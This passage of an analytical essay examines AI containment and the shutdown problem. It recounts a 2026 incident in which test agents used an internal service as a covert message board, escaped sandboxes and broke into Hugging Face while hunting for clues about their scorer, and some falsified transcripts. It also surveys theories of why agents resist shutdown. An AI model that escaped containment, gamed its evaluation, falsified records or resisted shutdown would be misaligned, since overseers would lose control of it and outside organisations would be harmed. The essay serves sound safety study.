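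McCandlish's other reason for not publishing what caused the speed-up was that it might give others a roadmap for going faster, and so increase the danger. He may well be right, but his reason is awkward for anyone who says that harm comes from the use of knowledge rather than from study, because here a laboratory is restricting knowledge for safety's sake. They can reply that other developers would still be the ones to cause the harm, but McCandlish evidently didn't think that this settled whether to publish.

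The test of place is easier to pass. The Indian Express reports that the systems behind the acceleration were unreleased internal models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. By that test, all of this is research as long as the models' actions stay internal. But according to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked their actions and blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000. Many of the blocked decisions may have been harmless, but it is hard to describe 30,000 working agents as an object of study.

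To pass the test of effect, a laboratory has to vouch for both the model doing the work and the model it helps to make, which doesn't exist yet. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns that automated research could amplify other risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. People disagree even about models that already exist. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

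Faster development makes the estimate harder. Suppose a thorough safety review takes three months and a new model takes twelve, so the reviewers finish long before the next model arrives. If development becomes twice as fast, the review takes up half the time between models. If the speed doubles twice more, the next model arrives when the last one's review is only half done. These figures are invented, and METR measured rising benchmark scores, which may not mean shorter gaps between models. But a laboratory whose research speeds up while its reviews don't will gradually know less about the risk it is imposing.

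Research on self-improvement can still be pure. A student can let a toy program design a slightly better one on a computer with no network connection, then delete both, and pass all three tests. A thinking machine that designs its successor is different because it is capable enough to affect the world outside the experiment. If a university ran it out of curiosity, the work might pass the test of aim, but it could pass the test of effect only if people could contain the machine or stop it in time.

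### The cost of a wide definition

If research ends as soon as someone uses a model, much harmless academic work may become regulated use. An example is a linguist running a small model over medieval letters. Some European researchers now share McCarthy's worry about vague rules.

Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, argue that the AI Act's research exemptions are too unclear to protect the people they were meant for. On their reading, a system loses its protection once researchers use it in a real environment with real data. They ask whether someone must then check the trained model all the way back to its origin, which they consider practically impossible. A group that fine-tunes someone else's model (trains it a little further for its own purposes) might also become a provider with legal duties. Large companies can hire people to work this out, but small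 research centres often can't. Bizzaro and Napolitano fear that researchers will choose projects because those projects are legally safe, and point out that special rules for science in European data protection law have often added bureaucracy.

Their paper is a position statement based on reading the law. It doesn't identify a project that the AI Act has delayed or stopped, so it is better evidence of confusion about the law than of damage to research. Confusion can still do harm, especially to a group with a two-year grant and no lawyer.

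The objection is strongest against rules based on motive or on whether a system is used at all. It is much weaker against a rule like California's, which exempts anyone who hasn't trained a very large model. The linguist doesn't have to prove that curiosity is her only motive, and no official has to decide whether her work on medieval letters counts as a product. The law would matter to her university only if it began training models on the scale of the biggest companies.

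But a threshold based on the computation used in training can miss small projects with large effects. A group might download a powerful, freely available model and fine-tune it to remove its restraints. This would use about as much computation as ordinary university work, but its effect might be much closer to that of releasing a new and dangerous model, particularly if the group published the result.

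## Whether containment holds

A laboratory could contain almost any program by running it on a computer with no network connection, in a locked and shielded room, and then destroying the computer without looking at the results. Nothing harmful would get out, but nobody would learn anything. Once someone reads the results, the program has affected the world outside the room. Premise 3 therefore has to mean that only harmless things get out, and somebody has to be able to tell which things are harmless.

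### Sealed or useful

Butler Lampson, an American computer scientist, described this difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), though he wasn't thinking of intelligent machines. He imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that none of the data reaches the program's owner. Total isolation would work, but most programs need other programs to do their job. Lampson also noticed that a program can leak information through covert channels, his term for routes that weren't built for communication. A program might alternate between working hard and idling, and another program on the same computer could read the slowdowns as ones and zeros. Closing every covert channel could take a lot of resources, so he suggested that customers who could tolerate a small leak might limit how fast information got through.

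The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar point in *The Singularity* (2010). He considered a "leakproof" version of Good's intelligence explosion, in which ever more intelligent machines develop inside a simulated world and no information gets out. People couldn't even watch such a world, because watching lets information out, and what they saw might change what they did. Chalmers also worried about information getting in, since machines that knew about their makers would be better at influencing them. He still thought it safer to begin in a simulated world than in the real one.

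One compromise is to build a machine that only answers questions. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined this design, which they called an Oracle AI, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted machine but would still be potentially dangerous. An oracle can affect the world through people who follow its answers, such as someone who asks how to cure a disease and carries out a plan she can't check.

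People can restrict a machine's output further by allowing only yes-or-no answers. Twenty such answers can form 2²⁰ sequences, or about a million. A one-megabyte computer program contains about eight million yes-or-no choices. The restriction is therefore severe, but a laboratory has to let a machine write software to find out whether it can.

The person reading the answers may also be the weak point. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky twice played a confined AI, typing to a volunteer who had promised to keep him in, and both times the volunteer let him out. He never published the conversations, so the episode is hard to use as evidence, but it suggests that an AI could persuade someone to release it through text alone.

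Laboratories have mostly moved from oracles, which only answer questions, to agents. An agent needs access to files, software and often other computers before it can do anything worth studying, and each of these is a possible way out of containment that somebody has to guard.

### The proof from the halting problem

Some computer scientists think the difficulty is one of mathematical principle. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) call a superintelligent machine containable if some control procedure stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. The procedure needs a checker that, given any program and any input, always finishes and correctly reports whether running that program on that input would harm people. They prove that nobody can write such a checker.

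Their proof relies on a result that Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently in 1936. No program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a decider existed, someone could write a program that runs the decider on its own code and then does the opposite of what the decider predicts. The program would run for ever if the decider predicted that it would stop, and stop if the decider predicted that it would run for ever, so the decider would be wrong in both cases.

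Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would also solve this halting problem:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. Running *T* hurts nobody, because *T* only computes. So HaltHarm harms people if *T* stops on *I*, and otherwise does not.
4. A checker that could always tell whether HaltHarm is harmful could therefore always tell whether *T* stops.
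5. No program can always tell whether *T* stops, so no such checker exists.

Goldbach's conjecture shows how hard the checker's task can be. In 1742 Christian Goldbach proposed, in effect, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved it or found an exception. Let *T* search through the even numbers and stop if it finds an exception. HaltHarm is then dangerous only if the conjecture is false, so the checker would have to settle the conjecture to determine whether HaltHarm is safe.

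Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligent machines by assuming that such a machine could run any program, receive any input from the world, and take at least one harmful action. Checking the machine would then be at least as hard as checking every program.

### What the proof leaves open

The theorem is sound, but it barely depends on the machine's intelligence. HaltHarm is two lines long, and a very stupid machine could run it. Alfonseca and colleagues more or less acknowledge this by observing that nobody can prove that opening an application on a phone won't eventually lead to nuclear war. People use their phones anyway, with good reason. Alfonseca and colleagues may be right to doubt that this practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence, but that doubt isn't part of their proof.

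The theorem also rules out only a method that works for every program. People may still be able to settle a particular case, as they have since done with one of the paper's own illustrations, the busy beaver. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes as many symbols before stopping as any machine with the same number of internal states can. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 machines with five states had still not been proved to run forever. The longest-running five-state machine known to stop took 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge published a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine runs longer than this and then stops. Its members had settled all the remaining machines, using different methods for different kinds.

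Engineers can do something similar for useful software. In 2009 an Australian team completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, behaves as its specification requires. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such techniques work only for restricted programs and inputs, and that nobody could restrict a machine this way and still expect it to help with epidemics or climate change. Their argument is persuasive about the machine, but a laboratory could verify the barrier instead, because a barrier can be small and its designers know what it is supposed to do.

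A barrier can also work without predicting anything. If HaltHarm does its damage through some device, a technician can make the program safe by unplugging the device, without knowing any number theory. She could also leave the device connected and end the program after an hour, if she had checked that the search would take longer than that. The theorem doesn't apply to her because she isn't trying to let through everything harmless. A guard who refuses every request never lets a harmful one past. If he instead approves only what he can prove safe, his only mistakes are refusals of harmless requests, though these will include a lot of useful work. So the theorem rules out a barrier that stops everything harmful and lets through everything harmless, which is a precise version of the dilemma about the sealed room.

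The third step also rests on an odd assumption. The proof needs *T* to run without touching anything outside, and Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by saying that a Turing machine, the idealised computer of the theory, is isolated from the external world. This is true of the theoretical machine, but such isolation is containment in the ordinary sense, and whether a real computer achieves it depends on how people have built and connected it.

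### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with reduced safeguards to measure everything they could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart. The sandboxes were connected to an internal service that supplied the software the agents needed for their tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents used this service to leave one another messages, and that they reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in it. Their use of the service to pass messages closely resembles one of Lampson's covert channels.

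| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocks out the internal service; staff repair it and resume the tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
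| 19 July | An alert about activity inside OpenAI's own network leads staff to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories (Avcioglu, 2026). They also obtained some internal data and many of the company's credentials. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from a foothold on one server to administrative access in several parts of the system in less than 13 hours. In the following week, agents also gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

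Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did, although OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs of trouble inside their own company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company didn't yet know whose they were. OpenAI found out almost by accident, when staff investigating the separate alert on their own network found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When they asked for the credentials to be cancelled, they learned that some already had been, a detail Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

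METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best outside count. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 then joined the attack. Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR says the report discloses any redactions important to its conclusions. Because there was so much material, the researchers left much of the reading to AI agents. One of these agents had taken part in the attack, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the researchers didn't think it had deceived them but couldn't confirm this. The figures are probably accurate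 enough for the argument.

The agents were trying to pass a test and don't seem to have wanted freedom. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible, and they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already worked out the answers by cheating, but they had inferred that the automatic scorer would check how they got them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. OpenAI says the scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their marks.

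The incident is a problem for LeCun's argument that machines are safe because they have no drive to dominate or survive. He may be right about the drives, but these agents did the damage without them. The incident also undermines his line between research and application, if research ends when a company launches a product. The main model involved in breaking into strangers' computers was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a small number of its staff used. A commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

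### Unlocked doors

Other companies' models reached outside systems too, mostly without having to break out. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside contractor they did have access, and they treated real companies as part of the exercise. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes another case, from January, which Anthropic's first search had missed. The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no more, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In a separate test by the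 UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had connected it deliberately. Google called the internet access that led Gemini into three companies' systems unexpected, which leaves unclear whether the access was already open or Gemini bypassed a restriction to get it.

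The Anthropic cases are almost no evidence that capable models can overcome barriers, because no working barrier stood in their way. OpenAI's case is considerable evidence of this. All of the cases bear on whether laboratories contain their models, since the lack of a barrier made the affected organisations no better off. Two of the three organisations affected in Anthropic's cases hadn't noticed anything until the company told them.

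### A repairable fault or a losing battle

On one reading, the Hugging Face incident was an ordinary security failure that happened to involve AI, with lapses familiar from serious accidents at other large organisations. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it keeps on for customers, and hadn't extended its monitoring to these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. The leaders who handled the outage in early July didn't know about the message board, although another team had seen agents using it in May.

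OpenAI's figures support this reading. The company uses other models to read the reasoning an agent writes as it works, and says the current version of this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software customers get.

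Both figures come from OpenAI, which had improved its monitor with hindsight before testing it on the incident, and an attack is easier to detect once its method is known. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, although OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the records its monitors use. Even a hundredfold improvement may not be enough, because one successful attack may suffice when agents can tell each other what they have found. If one run in 100 attacks the infrastructure, 30,000 runs produce 300 attacks, and a hundredfold reduction still leaves three.

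A more basic problem with blaming the reduced safeguards is that OpenAI reduced them on purpose, because a test with all of them on wouldn't have shown what the models could do. Anthropic does the same, and says this is safe only if the test is properly contained. So a laboratory relies most on containment when it has removed the other protections. It could still leave the monitors running, since they don't have to interfere with the test, and OpenAI now requires them for its more capable models.

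The other reading is that barriers become less effective as models improve. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, told Axios that relying only on securing the test environment is a "losing battle" because the agents will be much more capable within six months. If they have the same motives, they will look for the remaining holes and be better at finding them.

In early July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken over the internal service. They closed the routes they knew of and restarted the tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents were on the internet again through a different flaw. The failed repair looks bad for the view that engineers can fix such things and move on, but it wasn't a fair test of that view because the staff had misunderstood the problem. They had treated it as a broken service, when the real trouble was that hundreds of agents were looking for a way out.

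September's events can also be read either way. An ordinary configuration error led to OpenAI's second pause, even after much more thorough repairs. The company's own agents then found flaws in its defences, which shows that those defences were weaker than people thought, but also that people can find such flaws first if they use the same models to look.

Cotra's argument is strongest for large, complicated environments with many services, any of which may contain a flaw. It is weaker for a small barrier that does very little. However intelligent a program is, it can't use a network connection that doesn't exist, though a person might carry something out for it. Defenders also gain from better models. Hugging Face used AI to help detect the intrusion and to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The first commercial models it tried refused to help because they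 couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so it used an openly available one. Cotra wants developers to stop training models that are so motivated to cheat, and to have common rules that someone enforces, but she doesn't conclude that containment is useless.

By itself, the July incident fits the first reading better. Several fairly easy measures might have prevented it, and OpenAI has since adopted many of them. But even if the first reading is right, we can't be confident that a thinking machine would be contained, because OpenAI has tested the repairs only against today's models.

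### Data that could decide it

A breach requires a model to try to get out and then to succeed, so the chance of one in a single run is

P(breach) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

Suppose one run in 100 includes an escape attempt and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The chance of a breach is then one in 100,000 per run, and about 10 per cent over 10,000 independent runs. If the next model is ten times as likely to succeed when it tries, the chance over those runs rises to about 63 per cent. Either training that makes attempts ten times rarer or repairs that make success ten times rarer would bring it back to about 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but the two camps need to measure the real rates of attempts and successes, because they disagree about whether repairs and training can keep up with models' ability to escape.

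The evidence on attempts is mixed. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind its research model, the model began probing forbidden infrastructure more often because it had sometimes been rewarded for doing so. Of the three Anthropic models described in July, the oldest carried on after recognising that its targets were real. Mythos 5 suspected that they were real but convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest model stopped when it realised the targets were real. Anthropic warns against drawing much from three uncontrolled cases. Some of OpenAI's agents also read the message board and declined to join in.

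A laboratory could measure success separately by keeping one barrier fixed and having a series of increasingly capable models attack it, each with the same instructions and amount of computation. It could then repair the barrier and repeat the series.

| Measurement | If the failures are ordinary and repairable | If barriers weaken with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Breach rate of a fixed barrier | Roughly level from one model to the next | Rises with each model |
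| Time a repaired barrier lasts against the newest model | Gets longer | Gets shorter |
| Causes of breaches | Mostly mistakes that a careful check would have caught | More and more flaws that nobody knew about |

These trials would have to take place behind a second barrier. Testers would also have to tell the models to try to break out, since one that recognised the test might otherwise hold back.

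Laboratories could already publish some of this. The most useful figures would be how many runs there were, how many included an attempt to get past the barrier, and how many of those the barrier stopped. Without a count of blocked attempts, nobody can tell a strong barrier from one that few models have tested. Anthropic has at least given a total, and its six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. That rate is a minimum, because the search behind it missed the January case. It also mainly measures how often models used a way out that was already open.

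## Whether a rational agent would accept being switched off

MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess and other games, never resists being switched off, because it has no information that people can do this and no means of preventing them. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, contrasts it with an agent that knows about its off switch and can interfere with it. Whether that agent shuts down when people try to switch it off depends partly on its preferences. A laboratory with perfect containment might never need to know how the agent would respond, but its response could matter a great deal after a breach.

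Theorists have tried to work out in advance whether a rational agent would accept being switched off. They call anything that chooses between options an agent, and say it prefers an option if it reliably chooses that option, whether or not it feels anything. A rational agent is, roughly, one whose choices are consistent and serve its goals.

### Why staying on is useful

*The basic AI drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argued that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to protect itself. Nick Bostrom's *The superintelligent will* (2012) stated the general idea, now known as instrumental convergence, that some intermediate aims would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations. Money is one such aim for people. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so staying switched on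 is the obvious example for machines.

Suppose that a robot fetches coffee successfully 99 times in 100 if nobody interferes, and that there is a 5 per cent chance of someone switching it off on the way. Its overall chance of success is about 94 per cent. If it can block the switch, and the delay lowers its chance only to 98 per cent, it does better by blocking. This holds even if the robot has no fear of death, as long as it has a goal and no strong enough reason to leave the switch alone. LeCun replied to Russell that the robot would have no reason to stay on after delivering the coffee. That is true, but the robot could still have a reason to prevent a shutdown before the delivery.

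*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, puts the argument in mathematical form. Shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on leaves many open. If an agent could end up in any of ten states, one of which is being off, the best state for a randomly chosen goal would be one of the other nine about 90 per cent of the time.

However, laboratories don't choose goals at random. Joseph Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to the general argument, allows in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that engineers may not find it very hard to train machines not to seek power. Human evolution involved no such training. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), convergence results are more likely to predict behaviour where agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and the coffee robot has no such chance.

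Nate Soares and three colleagues named the opposite disposition "corrigibility" in 2015. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises their conditions. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety devices, and preserves their control as the system evolves. Soares and his colleagues tried to produce such an agent by adjusting its goal. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), they could at best make it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. An indifferent agent has no reason to resist shutdown, but it also has no reason to repair a broken switch.

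### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who include Russell, wanted an agent with a positive reason to keep its off switch. In their game, a robot is trying to do what is good for a human but isn't sure what that is. It is considering one action and has three options. It can act at once, without consulting her. It can propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

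Suppose, with invented figures, that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2. If the human never makes a mistake, deferring to her is worth 6, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because it gains information from her decision.

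Real people make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a general formula for the value of deferring to them. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

This beats acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4. The limit tightens as the robot becomes more confident.

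| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Robot defers if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 40% of the time |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10*e* | 5% of the time |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 − 10*e* | 0.1% of the time |

In this example, a robot that leans towards acting will defer only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is, so the more confident it is, the less willing it is to defer. A completely certain robot would gain nothing by asking a perfect human, and would do worse by asking one who could be wrong.

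A robot should sometimes keep people from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible to show her a big red off switch. But if training has given a robot a mistaken idea of what people want and made it confident in that idea, it will bypass them in just the cases where they most need the switch.

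The robot has more reason to defer when a bad action would do more harm. If a bad action would lose 100 instead of 10, the robot with 95 per cent confidence gets 4.5 by acting and 9.5 − 14.5*e* by deferring, where *e* is the person's error rate. It should therefore defer even to someone who is wrong one time in three.

Losses from waiting have the opposite effect. The game assumes that waiting loses nothing, and its main results depend on that assumption, according to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024). When the agent is 95 per cent confident and the stakes are equal, asking a perfect human gains only half a point, so the agent does better not to ask if the delay loses more than that. Wiener worried about machines that work much faster than their operators, and such a machine would have a long wait for almost any human answer.

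The robot may also have other ways to find out what the human wants. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves recognised that the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* also conjectures that real agents will usually treat their goals as settled, which would remove the main reason for deferring in the game. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested a rival possibility, that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown will produce a stable disposition to defer. Nobody has proved either claim.

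### When the human knows less

Even a perfectly rational human may lack information that the machine has. Garber and colleagues illustrate the problem with an assistant helping someone delete files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has either legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

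| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0 she could gain 3 or lose 5, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she could lose 1 or gain 5, so she agrees. The average result is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. This is the best they can do without telling each other what they know, so an assistant that wants exactly what she wants should run the code without asking her half the time.

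Garber and colleagues prove that whichever side knows everything the other knows can safely make the decision alone. But in some cases an AI defers less even when the human is told a little more, the AI is told a little less, or the two can exchange a short message. Extra information can make a better joint plan possible, and under that plan the AI may ask the human less often.

Full disclosure would work in the file example. If the assistant told her which code it had, she could choose correctly in all four cases, for an average of 2. Disclosing everything relevant is harder for a thinking machine, which may have drawn on thousands of documents that nobody has time to read. It could summarise them, but then she would depend on its judgement about what to leave out. She would also find it hard to distinguish an assistant that bypassed her because it knew better from one that only thought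 it did.

### Thornley's theorems

Both games assume that the machine is trying to serve the human. Thornley drops that assumption. He defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

In his First Theorem, the agent can try to prevent the press, leave the button alone or try to cause the press. It expects someone to press the button with probability *f*, *g* or *h* respectively, where *f* < *g* < *h*. Let *P* be what it expects to happen if somebody presses the button, and *U* what it expects if nobody does. Its options are then three gambles:

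- Prevent: *f*P + (1 − *f*)U
- Leave: *g*P + (1 − *g*)U
- Cause: *h*P + (1 − *h*)U

An agent that prefers *U* to *P* wants as much of the probability as possible on *U*, so it tries to prevent the press. An agent that prefers *P* tries to cause it. The theorem applies to any agent that meets six conditions:

1. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead and acts on its predictions.
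3. It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.
4. If it is indifferent between two results, it doesn't care how probability is divided between them.
5. If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
6. It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X. In symbols, for any *p* > *q*, X ≻ Y if and only if *p*X + (1 − *p*)Y ≻ *q*X + (1 − *q*)Y.

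The theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between *U* and *P*. Thornley's Second Theorem shows why a useful agent will seldom lack such a preference. It adds the condition that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

Suppose an agent can discover from zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, and for a given length it always prefers more facts. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long one, it must prefer four in a short run to two in a long one, because it prefers four in a short run to three. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and by this reasoning the agent can lack a preference in at most six. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, so it has a reason to care about the shutdown button.

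One might hope that tampering would be too much trouble. The Third Theorem concerns agents that will accept less now for more later, as an agent must if it is to be much use. Suppose that the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts in its second period than 50 in its first, and that an empty period before shutdown makes no difference to it. Then

⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ ≻ ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ ∼ ⟨50, shutdown⟩,

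where ∼ means that it is indifferent. It would give up 50 facts in the first period to prevent shutdown in the second. A more patient agent would give up more.

Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the obvious remedy, which is to train the agent to dislike tampering so that it no longer meets the third condition. If engineers penalised an agent for blocking someone's way to the button, it might learn only not to do that. It could still use misleading arguments to talk the person out of pressing the button, build a decoy or get another agent to help. Its dislike of tampering might also be too weak to hold when it found an opportunity much more attractive than any it had met in training.

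### Goals that fit the training

Thornley's theorems don't show how likely an agent is to want to stay on, a question Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to answer in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They start from the premise that several goals can fit the same training. In the computer game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end, because both goals had fitted its training perfectly.

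Krakovna and Kramar of DeepMind consider a trained agent in a completely new situation. It can shut down, which gives it a reward once, or carry on and perhaps return to some place repeatedly. Suppose it values a reward at 90 per cent of the same reward one step earlier. A reward of 1 at every step is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

If a goal gives an agent 20 for shutting down and 1 for each of the ten visits it could make to a certain room by staying on, the agent shuts down, because 20 is more than 10. If the two rewards are swapped, the visits are worth 200 and shutting down is worth 1, so the agent stays on. The agent never faced either choice in training, so both goals fit the training equally well.

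If there are *n* such rooms, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* swapped versions that favour staying on. If all these goals are equally likely, the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of at least *n*/(*n* + 1), or 90 per cent for nine rooms. The argument uses a theorem from Turner and Tadepalli (2022). Their paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, shows that agents can have such tendencies without being perfect optimisers.

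Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions: the agent learns a definite goal, every goal that fits the training is equally likely, the agent doesn't discount the future too heavily, and it can't return from the new situation to any state it met in training.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad examines how people use these results to argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He thinks the results address too broad a question. The argument depends on whether an agent would stop on request when continuing would lead to catastrophe. A machine that resists a pointless interruption to its calculations might still stop to prevent a catastrophe.

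He first objects that an agent may have many goals, and that respect for human wishes may be one of them. Staying on may help it fetch coffee but go against those wishes, so we can't predict what the agent will do overall from what serves one goal. Extinction would also wreck many of the goals an agent might have.

This is a sound objection to the simple version of instrumental convergence. But the agent's respect for people would have to outweigh its other goals, and Thornley's worry about weak aversions applies here too. A human catastrophe also wouldn't hinder every goal. For example, a machine that calculates digits of pi needs electricity and working computers, though at present it also needs people to maintain them.

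Thorstad next objects that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has picked up on a walk but drops it when told to. A request changes the agent's beliefs, because a person's wish to stop it is evidence that something terrible may be about to happen. It also makes tampering an act of defiance. An agent that respects people's wishes will object to defying an order even if it doesn't mind tampering as such, so it no longer meets the third condition.

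The numbers from the off-switch game suggest how strong this evidence is. Take the robot that is 95 per cent confident, and a human who is wrong one time in ten. When she reaches for the switch, the robot should revise its confidence to

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68.

An agent asked to shut down should still carry on if the possible gain and loss are equal, but it should stop if the possible loss is more than about twice the gain. Thorstad is discussing catastrophes, where the possible loss is enormous, so he is right about any agent that counts a human catastrophe as a loss. An agent that cares only about coffee doesn't count it as one, and learns from the request only that someone is coming to switch it off.

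The best reply is that an agent that would comply with a request to stop may still have a reason to make sure nobody makes one, for instance by hiding whatever would alarm people. Thorstad's definition of the problem includes not preventing such requests, but his argument about evidence mostly covers an agent that has already received one.

Finally, he objects to the assumption that every goal compatible with training is equally likely. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake, the first she has seen. She could steal it, kill it or frighten children with it, but having these options doesn't make her much less likely to walk away, because she already knows that stealing is wrong. AI models also learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. Similarly, a model that has learned to honour shutdown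 requests may honour them in new situations.

This seems to me decisive against 90 per cent as a forecast, though not against the worry behind it.

Suppose training makes each goal that favours shutdown *k* times as likely as each of its swapped versions. In the simplest case, the chance of avoiding shutdown falls from *n*/(*n* + 1) to *n*/(*n* + *k*). With nine rooms, the chance is 10 per cent if *k* is 81 and 1 per cent if *k* is 891. The value of *k* depends on the training and can't be derived from a theorem. CoinRun is a reminder that *k* can be low even when the training looked successful.

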